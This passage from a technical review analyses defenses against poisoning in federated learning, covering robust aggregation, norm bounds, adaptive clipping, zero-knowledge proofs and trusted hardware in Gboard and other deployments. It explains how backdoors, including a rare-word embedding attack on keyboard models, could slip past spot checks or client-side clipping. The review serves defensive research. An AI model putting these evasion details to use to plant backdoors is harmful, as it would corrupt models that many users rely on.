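| 5,000 | 0.01% | 7 | 1.4ζ² |

None of these limits is informative. Even the lowest allows an average gradient longer than the typical disagreement between honest clients, and a model that has learned nothing may meet that limit. The limits are loose partly because the proof introduces a large constant, which needn't reflect real damage, and partly because the number of attackers in a round varies by chance. If 0.1% of clients are attackers, a round of 50 clients contains 0.05 attackers on average, but over 500 rounds the server has to tolerate four in the same round.

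Larger rounds help because the attackers' share then varies less. Allouah and colleagues also calculated how many clients per round are enough to make the guarantee as good as it can be, up to a constant factor. For small f, it is about

(3/f) · ln(4T / (1 − p)) + 2

where T is the number of rounds and p the desired probability. With 500 rounds and p = 99%, this comes to about 370 clients at a compromised fraction of 10%, but about 36,600 at 0.1%, far more than production systems normally sample. The seven clients per round that suffice at 0.1% to avoid an attacker majority are thus nowhere near enough for a strong guarantee.

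More local training reduces the error from random noise, because each client's update averages over more examples. In the group's experiments, it made the model more accurate under the stronger attacks. But it doesn't reduce the error that comes from differences between clients.

### Clipping changes in the gradient

Malinovsky and colleagues usually clip the change in each client's gradient instead of the gradient itself, which avoids much of the harm that clipping does to unusual clients. In the example with ten clients, the tenth client's gradient always differs from the others' by 10. But if x moves by 0.1, all ten gradients change by exactly 0.1, so a bound on the change affects every client equally.

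More generally, they assume that a gradient changes by at most L times the length of the model's step, for some constant L. A bound of L times that length therefore never clips an honest client, however unusual its data.

In the occasional rounds when a larger sample of clients sends full gradients, the server again has to combine very different gradients with a robust rule, and the sample must not contain too many attackers. Allouah and colleagues calculate that the final error can be of order ζ²/p, where p here is the probability of such a round. To keep computation comparable, p must be one over the number of examples per client, so with 50 examples per client the error would be up to 50 times as large as it needs to be.

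### How different are the clients in the experiments?

Most experiments create heterogeneity by dividing an ordinary dataset among simulated clients. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli et al., 2026) points out that the way researchers divide the data determines how similar the clients' updates are. The usual method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A large α gives every client nearly the same mix, while a small α gives each client mostly one or two classes.

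For ten equally common classes, the chance that two random examples from the same client belong to the same class is

(1 + α) / (1 + 10α)

This is 18% for α = 1, 25% for α = 0.5, 33% for α = 0.3 and 55% for α = 0.1, compared with 10% if all clients had the same mix. Some papers instead divide each class among the clients, which also gives clients different amounts of data, so the same α doesn't always mean exactly the same thing.

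In their production-scale study, Shejwalkar and colleagues used α = 1. Recent papers often use α = 0.1, which makes clients differ much more. It isn't clear which value is closer to a real phone keyboard, because α describes how unevenly classes are spread across clients, while phone users differ in language, vocabulary and style. FEMNIST's differences between clients are more natural because they come from real writers, but it isn't keyboard text.

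### When plain averaging does better

If robust rules discard honest clients and attackers can do only limited harm, the defense may do more damage than the attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li et al., 2024) proves that this can happen. Its attackers have wrong labels but otherwise follow the training protocol, like users of a shared spam filter who mark spam as legitimate. Such attackers can't send arbitrary updates, so the proof assumes that each attacker's gradient stays within some distance A of the honest average.

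A fraction f of such attackers can shift the plain average by at most f · A. For small f, the best general guarantee for a robust rule limits the shift to about √f · ζ. Plain averaging therefore has the better guarantee unless A exceeds about ζ/√f, which is about 3ζ when 10% of clients are compromised and 32ζ when 0.1% are. When honest clients already differ greatly, a client with wrong labels may not be much further from the average than they are. Peng and colleagues show that in that case the error of averaging is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, whatever share of the clients is poisoned.

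They proved that the assumption about A holds for softmax regression, a simple kind of classifier, and checked it by experiment for neural networks. They poisoned 10% of clients in their tests and describe the 0.1% studied by Shejwalkar and colleagues as restrictive. But the proof doesn't cover model poisoners, who can make A as large as they like.

A norm bound limits how far attackers can move the average. If no update is longer than B, an attacker's update can't be more than 2B from the honest average, so 0.1% of clients can shift the result by at most 0.002B. This suggests that clipping updates before averaging them could keep much of plain averaging's advantage while withstanding model poisoning. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't account for the harm that clipping does to honest clients with unusual data.

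Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, provide experimental evidence on both sides. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten clients, three of them malicious, at α = 0.1. Clients used momentum, sending a running average of their recent updates. In the first attack in the table, the malicious clients send the honest average plus a shift proportional to how much honest updates vary. In the second, they reverse their own honest updates, and in the third they send the reverse of the honest average, multiplied by up to 100. All rules except plain averaging and PRODIGY first mix each update with its nearest neighbors.

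| Rule | Shift, similar clients | Shift, α = 0.1 | Reversed updates, α = 0.1 | Reversed and enlarged average, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 78.6% | 23.6% | 64.0% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.9% | 11.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Krum | 79.9% | 18.8% | 39.6% | 63.0% |
| Centered clipping | 80.5% | 25.5% | 61.9% | 36.5% |
| PRODIGY | 84.4% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 66.1% |

Plain averaging did best against reversed updates, including on FEMNIST, where it reached 87% with 100 clients while the other rules reached 79% to 83%. Ergisi and colleagues explain that averaging doesn't favor any client's direction, whereas the other rules sometimes mistake attackers for honest clients. Reversing an update doesn't make it longer, so a norm bound that doesn't alter honest updates should do about as well as plain averaging.

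However, the advantage depended on momentum, which phones can't use if they take part only once. Without momentum, the same attack reduced plain averaging to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

The other attacks show that plain averaging isn't safe in general. The enlarged-average attack ruined it, and a single update of unlimited size can do the same. A norm bound would shrink such an update, but that might not be enough with three attackers among ten very different clients. If c = 0.1, seven honest updates of length B add up to a length of about 3.3B, and three attackers can contribute 3B in the opposite direction. With one attacker in 1,000 clients, the honest updates would add up to about 317B, against the attacker's B.

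Heterogeneity made the most difference to the shift attack. When clients were similar, the attack lowered each rule's accuracy by only a few points, but at α = 0.1 it left most rules close to guessing. The attack keeps its malicious updates within the range of variation among honest ones, so it can shift them further when honest updates vary more. PRODIGY, the group's own rule, held up better because it gives less weight to updates that are suspiciously similar.

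The damage fell quickly as the share of attackers shrank. In tests with 20 clients and no momentum, the trimmed mean's accuracy under this attack was 16% with six attackers, 32% with four and 53% with two. Two attackers are still 10% of the clients, which is 100 times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

### Norm bounding at several levels of heterogeneity

*BackDFL* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It is a benchmark for backdoors in decentralized training, where clients exchange models with their neighbors instead of a server. In its tests on traffic signs, with α between 0.3 and 1 and 15% of clients malicious, norm clipping and weak DP became markedly worse at stopping the backdoor as clients became more different. FLAME, which also filters out unusual updates, kept the backdoor's success rate between 3% and 6%, with an accuracy of at least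 92%. Strong heterogeneity therefore doesn't always favor the simpler defense.

These results may not carry over to a phone keyboard. If a client in a decentralized network has a few malicious neighbors, attackers may make up a much larger share of its neighbors than of the whole network. The table compares the test with other tests that used a Dirichlet split.

| Test | Lowest α | Attackers' share of clients |
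|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, realistic limits | 1 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| *BackFed* | 0.5 | 10% |
| *BackDFL*, heterogeneity test | 0.3 | 15% |
| Ergisi and colleagues | 0.1 | 10% to 30% |

The tests with highly heterogeneous clients all have many attackers, and the one test with few attackers has only moderately heterogeneous clients. No published test seems to measure norm bounding alone at several levels of heterogeneity with at most 0.1% of clients compromised.

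The formula for canceling updates gives a rough idea of what such a test might find for untargeted attacks. In most settings with α = 1, compromising 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point under norm bounding. In large rounds, attackers' strength relative to honest clients is about f/√c, where f is the fraction of compromised clients and c is the average cosine between honest updates. A system with 0.1% attackers would therefore face an equally strong attack only if c were a hundredth as large as in those settings. That is a wide margin, but nobody has reported how similar the updates are on a real keyboard.

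A backdoor's survival depends on whether honest clients have data that corrects it, so there is no such margin to calculate for backdoors. When clients' data varies more, fewer clients will have data on any particular input.

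## Can a real system set and enforce the bound?

The estimates so far assume that the server has picked a sensible bound B and that no client can exceed it. Picking B mostly takes tuning. Enforcing it is harder because many federated systems hide individual updates from the server, so the server can't clip them.

### Too tight or too loose

A loose bound gives attackers room, while a tight one makes honest clients discard much of what they learned. The tests in *RoFL* give an idea of the range in between, for one attacker who takes part in every round and targets common inputs:

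| | Slows learning | Stops the backdoor at little cost | Lets the backdoor in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Photos | 1.0 | 5.0 | 30 |

A bound of 1.0 suited the digits but was too tight for the photos, so an operator can't copy a value from another system. The right bound also depends on the attack. Backdoors worked well once the bound reached about 15 times the median norm of honest updates, while an untargeted attack needed a bound of about 30 times that median.

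The protection from B also depends on the server learning rate η, since k attackers among n clients can move the model by up to ηkB/n. An operator who halves B and then doubles η to restore training speed gains no protection.

### How a fixed bound becomes loose

Honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges, while an attacker can keep sending updates of length B. In the digit test, 1.5 times the median honest norm ranged from 0.86 to 0.24, so the median ranged from 0.57 to 0.16. Suppose the high value came early and the low one late, and the server kept B at 0.86 throughout. The table assumes 30 clients per round, one of them malicious, and an average cosine of 0.1 between honest updates.

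| Stage | Typical honest norm | B | Attacker's update, compared with one honest update | Attacker's push, as a share of the honest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.5 times | 14% |
| Late, same bound | 0.16 | 0.86 | 5.4 times | 51% |
| Late, bound reset | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 times | 14% |

The attacker is the same in the first two rows. On the photos, the same rule gave bounds from 1.96 to 2.81, so a fixed bound of 2.81 would have stayed within about 2.2 times the median. Both tests began with partly trained models, and norms would probably vary more in a model trained from scratch.

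### Setting the bound from clients' reports

*RoFL* therefore recommends resetting B each round to 1.5 times the median of the norms that clients report. The server doesn't have to verify the reports, because a few false ones hardly affect a median. If a fraction f of a round's clients report enormous norms, the median moves up to the 0.5/(1 − f) quantile of the honest clients' norms. That is the 56th percentile with 10% liars and the 50.05th with 0.1%. An average wouldn't work, because a single client could raise it without limit by reporting an enormous norm. A norm by itself also reveals little about a client's data.

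Clients can reveal even less. In the method of *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019), each client sends a single bit that tells the server whether its norm is within the current bound. If q is the share of clients within the bound and γ is the share the operator wants, the server sets

B_new = B · exp(−λ(q − γ))

where λ controls the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and 80% of clients within the bound, B shrinks by about 6% in that round. The server needs only the total of the bits, to which it adds noise for privacy. A liar among 50 clients can change B by only about 0.4% per round.

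Google tried adaptive clipping on its keyboard, with mixed results. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report that a German model with adaptive clipping learned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds. They found that a fixed bound was more reliable and gave similar or slightly better accuracy. They recommend estimating the median norm with adaptive clipping in small trial runs, then fixing B at that value. For the British English model, the estimate settled at about 5, so a fixed bound would not have become much looser as training went on.

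A bound that follows the typical client also disadvantages unusual clients. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping at a fixed quantile leaves a bias that never disappears. In the earlier example, where the best value of x is 0 for nine clients and 10 for the tenth, the model settled at x = 0.11 with a fixed bound of 1. If the bound B is instead 1.5 times the median norm, the nine clients pull x down by 9x in total, while the tenth can pull it up by at most 1.5x. So x falls to 0, and the tenth client has no influence on the result. Varying the quantile during training can control the bias.

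### Proving that an update is short

Under secure aggregation, clients have to clip their own updates, and a malicious client can skip that step. The server can prevent this by requiring a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that an update is short without revealing the update itself. In *RoFL*, a round works like this:

1. The server sends the chosen clients the model and the bound.
2. Each client trains, clips its update, and rounds each parameter's change to a whole number w with 8 bits.
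3. For each w, the client takes a secret masking number r and sends the pair gʷhʳ and gʳ. Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to the exponents. The pair is a commitment: the server can't read w from it, and the client can't change w later.
4. The client sends range proofs, which convince the server that every w lies within the allowed range. For an L2 bound, it also commits to each w², proves that these really are the squares, and proves that they add up to less than B².
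5. The server checks the proofs and discards any client whose proof fails.
6. The server multiplies the remaining commitments together. Since gᵘhʳ · gʷhˢ = gᵘ⁺ʷhʳ⁺ˢ, the product is a commitment to the sum. The clients help the server recover the total of the masks, but not any single mask. The server removes that total and finds the sum by search, which is feasible because the sum is a fairly small number.
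7. The server checks the total of the masks against the gʳ values. If they disagree, a client has tampered with its mask, and the server abandons the round.

An L2 bound needs the range proofs for individual parameters as well as the proof about the sum of squares. The arithmetic is modular, so without the range proofs, a malicious client could choose a huge parameter value whose square wraps around to a small number.

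### What the proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 parameters, creating the L2 proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on one with two processors and 2 GB of memory. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server took about 20 seconds to check each client.

The computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Gboard's smallest language model has 2.4 million, so at the same rates each phone would have to compute for over an hour and upload nearly 700 MB per round. With 6,500 phones in a round, the server would need about two weeks of machine time, though it could divide the work among many machines.

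The clients can reduce this overhead by training only a smaller set of numbers that determines all the parameters. On the photos, this cut the estimated time per round from 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. Secure aggregation alone took 21 seconds.

Spot checks are another option when the bound applies to each parameter separately instead of to the L2 norm. The server waits until a client has committed to its update, then asks it to prove that a random sample of parameters is within the bound. *RoFL* assumes that a successful attack must push at least 0.5% of parameters over the bound. About 3,700 random checks would miss such an attack once in 100 million times. With a text model of 818,000 parameters, rounds with spot checks took 1.3 times as long as rounds with secure aggregation alone.

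The 0.5% assumption is reasonable for the image backdoors in the tests but doubtful for text. Yoo and Kwak's rare-word attack changes only the trigger word's embedding. In Gboard's models, that is 96 numbers out of at least 2.4 million, or at most 0.004%. In the smallest model, 3,700 random checks would miss all 96 about 86% of the time, so the attacker could usually make them as large as it liked. Spot checks also can't replace the full proof for an L2 bound, because a single unchecked parameter can make the sum of squares wrap around.

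### Cheaper proofs

Later protocols have nearly eliminated the extra bandwidth. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) let a client commit to its whole update with a single 256-bit value instead of one commitment per parameter. They compared how much data each client sends under ACORN and older protocols to prove that every parameter is within a limit, though some figures for the older protocols are extrapolations.

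| Protocol | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,000 parameters | If a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 0.7 MB | Nothing happens |
| Secure aggregation, no proofs | 45 KB | 1.0 MB | Nothing happens |
| *RoFL* | Over 2 MB | Over 51 MB | Server may have to abandon the round |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB | Server removes the client |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1.0 MB | Server abandons the round |
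| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1.4 MB | Server removes the client |

Computing time is still considerable. A client running ACORN-detect on a laptop needs up to 80 seconds for 250,000 parameters.

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), clients check each other's updates. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into coded shares and sends one to every other client. No small group of clients can reconstruct the update, but together the clients can check the proof, and the shares contain enough redundancy for the server to correct for clients who lie. The check can be almost any calculation on a single update, not only its norm. With 100 clients, training a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds per round. But the data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients, so EIFFeL suits a consortium of hospitals better than a large network of phones.

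The last column of the table matters more in large systems. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and each round has 6,500 phones, 48% of rounds include at least one attacker. Attackers who can't get past the bound could still make the server abandon about half of the rounds. ACORN-robust avoids this by removing the cheating clients, but with 1,000 clients it needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages per round, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each exchange. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three exchanges for any number of clients, with about 1.6 times the computation per client. Both protocols keep updates private only if the server follows the protocol.

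Enforcing the bound is easier for an organization that can split the work between several independent servers. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) checks the norm of an update that the client has divided into secret shares. This adds only a few percent to the data sent, compared with a 16- to 32-fold overhead for earlier methods. But the organization must find partners whom users will trust not to pool the shares, and according to *RoFL*, companies have struggled to set up such arrangements in practice.

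### Clipping inside protected hardware

Most of the ACORN group worked at Google, but Google has since chosen a different solution for its keyboard, which relies on trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a server's processor. The processor encrypts their memory, so even the server's owner can't normally read it. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program is running.

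*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works. A phone encrypts its contribution and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The approved program decrypts each contribution, clips it, adds up the results, and releases only a noisy total. The phone's owner can't skip the clipping because it happens after the upload, and the server's owner can't read the contribution.

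A program that can access each update separately could also compute a median or run Multi-Krum. Ordinary secure aggregation prevents both. The operator would still need a separate analysis to show that the result protects privacy.

Even on protected hardware, an observer can sometimes infer secrets from a program's timing or pattern of memory use. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) identifies such leaks in Google's platform that an insider could exploit to get around the privacy guarantee, and describes some of them as inevitable with current hardware. These leaks endanger privacy, but they don't help a malicious phone avoid the clip.

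### Gboard's old system: clipping for privacy

By 2023, Google had trained more than twenty Gboard language models with clipping and noise, and required differential privacy for future ones. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues published, each phone clips its own update. The server adds up the updates without checking their size, so a phone whose owner has replaced the software can exceed the bound.

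This makes sense for privacy, because the guarantee has to hide one person's data, and it does so if that person's own phone clips its update, whatever other phones do. Xu and colleagues promise privacy for "well-behaved clients". *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with differential privacy, likewise describes the clip in Google's production algorithm as a way to control how much one client can affect the result, so that the noise can hide that client's effect. A defense against poisoning, however, has to work when the client whose update needs clipping is misbehaving.

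With a clip norm of 5 and 6,500 phones per round, a phone that clips its update as instructed can change the average by at most 0.0008. The published algorithm sets almost no limit on a phone that skips the clipping. The server could have clipped updates again on arrival for all but the two models that used secure aggregation, but the algorithm has no such step. For those two, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, which limits a rogue phone's update only to about 200,000 times the clip norm. An attacker's main obstacles were therefore Android's own checks and the work of modifying the app.

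The noise was much stronger than in weak DP. Its standard deviation in any one direction was seven times the clip norm, which is the largest contribution an honest phone could make. In the digit test by Sun and colleagues, the ratio was roughly the reverse. Even the stronger noise couldn't outweigh a coordinated group's updates. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, the server would pick them about 1,300 times in 2,000 rounds. Even if every update were clipped, they could push the model by 1,300 clip norms in total, while the noise would add up to a few dozen clip norms at most.

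The formal guarantee doesn't help either. The seven models with a published ε had values between 5.1 and 9.6. At those values, the guarantee doesn't limit how much a single attacker can raise the probability of an outcome that would otherwise have a 1% chance.

The paper also weakens two assumptions behind the claim that attackers are rare. Gboard has about a billion installations, but each language and region has its own model, and Xu and colleagues estimate that between 0.8 and 16.6 million devices can take part in training each one. The smallest population is for Portuguese in Portugal, where 0.01% of the devices is 83 phones. At $25 each, those phones would cost about $2,100, compared with $2.5 million for 0.01% of all installations.

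The server also doesn't pick phones uniformly at random. A phone takes part only when it is charging and on Wi-Fi, and phones that are available more often get picked more often. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model that trained for 38 days, and that the average available phone contributed 0.55 times. If phones had to wait six days between contributions, as they did for some other Gboard models, an attacker's phone that was always plugged in could have contributed six times, about 11 times the average.

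### Gboard's new system: clipping on the server

Google now trains Gboard models in protected hardware, and phones no longer compute updates. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The server collects uploads for several days, then runs a program that does all the training, including the clipping that differential privacy requires.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone sends | An update each time it takes part | Encrypted training data, once |
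| Where the clipping happens | On the phone | In protected server hardware |
| Phones per round | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Standard deviation of the noise, in clip norms | About 7 | 5.16 for an English model |
| Can a modified phone skip the clip? | Yes | No, unless the hardware fails |

Daly and colleagues present this as a privacy improvement and don't test any poisoning attacks, but it should also make poisoning harder. An attacker can no longer write an update directly, which rules out model replacement, projected gradient ascent and Neurotoxin. The attacker also has to choose its data before training starts, so it can't adapt to the model from round to round. The program uses all the uploads about equally often, so a phone gains nothing by always being available. The program could also limit how many examples it accepts from each phone.

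An attacker can still upload false text, and in the *RoFL* tests, poisoned data alone was enough to plant backdoors on rare inputs. Google has so far used the new system only for models with up to 10 million parameters.

### Other deployments

*Papaya* (2021) describes Meta's production system, in which phones compute their own updates and hide them with random masks. The system also uses protected hardware, but for the narrower job of helping the server remove the combined mask from the sum of the updates. Neither the server nor the hardware needs access to any individual unmasked update, so any clipping would have to happen on the phone, where a malicious client could skip it.

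Apple adds up updates in the server's memory and uses differential privacy, according to Eichner and colleagues. The noise added for differential privacy requires a limit on each phone's contribution, which is enforced by clipping. Apple hasn't published the code for either the phone or the server, so outsiders can't check where the clipping happens.

Hospitals and banks could put protected hardware on the clients instead. Intel's OpenFL does this, and its server accepts an update only after checking which program produced it. A dishonest hospital then can't skip the clipping step or write its own update, though it can still feed the program false records.
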